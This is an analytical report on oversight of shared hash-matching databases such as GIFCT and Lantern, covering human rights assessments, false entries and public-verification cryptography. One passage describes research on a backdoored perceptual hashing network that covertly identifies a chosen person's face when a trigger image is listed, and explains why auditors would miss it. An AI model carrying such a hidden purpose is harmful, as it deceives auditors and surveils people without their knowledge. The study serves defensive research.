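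Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion did not conclude that companies should abandon shared databases, and one thought that refusing to use them would probably create greater human rights risks, particularly for children. Participants were most concerned about Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages, who they said were more likely to suffer wrongful enforcement. The published summary gives no figures for this. Without counts of errors by group or language, neither critics nor companies can show how large the problem is.

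### What the human rights assessments changed

BSR has assessed both programmes. Its 2021 assessment of GIFCT helped shape the wider criteria for the database. GIFCT also links the assessment to a change in its Operating Board, which is made up of technology companies. In December 2025, more than four years after the assessment, members elected Discord and Twitch to the board, giving smaller companies more influence. Users and civil society groups remain in advisory roles.

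The Tech Coalition commissioned BSR to assess Lantern before launching it in 2023. BSR recommended a strong quality-control process, an advisory board with experts from different fields, and monitoring of how Lantern works in languages other than English. It also suggested looking into independent audits and access for trusted researchers once the programme was more mature.

The Tech Coalition based its rules for participants, including the yearly compliance checks, on the assessment. The assessment also led to training on human rights, which BSR helped provide. In 2025, BSR carried out two further reviews, one of signals about AI-generated abuse material and the other of the financial sector's participation. On AI, it warned that there might be more material to deal with, that companies might need to give police more detailed information, and that more of the offenders might be children.

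The suggestions that would give outsiders the most insight have made less visible progress. Lantern's 2025 report describes no independent audit of its signals, and researchers still could not join the programme in 2024. BSR's reviews do not replace such an audit because they examine the programme's risks and rules, whereas Concentrix checked the individual entries on NCMEC's list. BSR also works for the organisations it assesses, which gives it access and expertise but makes it more of an adviser than an independent inspector.

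Good rules can also conflict with a programme's growth. In 2024, after legal and data protection reviews, the Tech Coalition said it was favouring smaller, higher-quality uploads over large ones. The following year, the number of uploaded signals more than tripled. The average quality of signals may still have improved, but the Tech Coalition has published no measure of it.

### False entries and hidden purposes

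Most of these controls assume that members' errors are honest mistakes. A dishonest member, or one under government pressure, could add the hash of a protest photo. A human reviewer should notice that the photo is harmless, but a company that removes matches automatically would censor it.

The hashing software itself could have a hidden purpose. *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain et al., 2023) describes a neural network trained to recognise copies of known images, as a normal perceptual hash does, and also the face of one chosen person. One image in the database that looked like illegal material was enough to activate the face recognition. The network then identified the person in 67% of cases and was no worse at finding copied images.

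This is more worrying than a false entry because an auditor could inspect every image on the list and see only what appeared to be ordinary illegal content. Jain and colleagues also found that the network did not work as a general face-recognition system, so testing it on random faces would not reveal its purpose. The attack requires control over how the network is trained, which an ordinary member of a hash-sharing consortium would not have. PDQ is less exposed because its method is public and does not depend on a trained network. The danger is greatest when one organisation supplies a secret neural hash to everyone else, particularly if it runs on people's own phones.

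Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer addressed the problem of trusting a secret list in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023). They designed cryptographic methods for services that check users' images against a list that users cannot see. The methods let the public verify three things:

- Outside groups have approved the list. For example, child protection organisations in several countries could each certify it, and users could confirm that the service was using the certified version.
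- A particular lawful image is not on the list. The service can prove this without revealing what the list contains.
- Users will eventually find out if the system wrongly matched one of their images.

The researchers describe these methods as practical but do not claim that technology can settle the whole dispute. Users still have to trust that the outside groups looked carefully and did not give in to the same government. Proving that one image is absent helps only if someone thinks to ask about that image. Certifying a list would not expose the attack that Jain and colleagues demonstrated, because the fault is in the hashing software.

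The third method would fill the largest gap in GIFCT's and Lantern's published controls, since neither programme promises to tell users about false matches. But it would not help much with disputes about accounts. If Company A wrongly reports Ana for fraud, her email address is on the list, so the match itself is correct. Only someone who examines the original evidence can find the mistake.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has published

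The Frontier Model Forum's main published controls are the nine permitted uses in its agreement and its antitrust safeguards. These controls mainly protect the companies from each other and do not ensure that a member's report is true.

The Forum does not appear to have published rules for checking a report about a suspected attacker, correcting a false one, informing the person concerned or responding to government requests. This matters little when members exchange jailbreaks, because a company can test a jailbreak on its own model. A report that a customer is a distiller is much harder to test. With only six members, a security team can call a colleague at another member and ask for the evidence, but that becomes less practical if the Forum admits more companies or automates its exchange.
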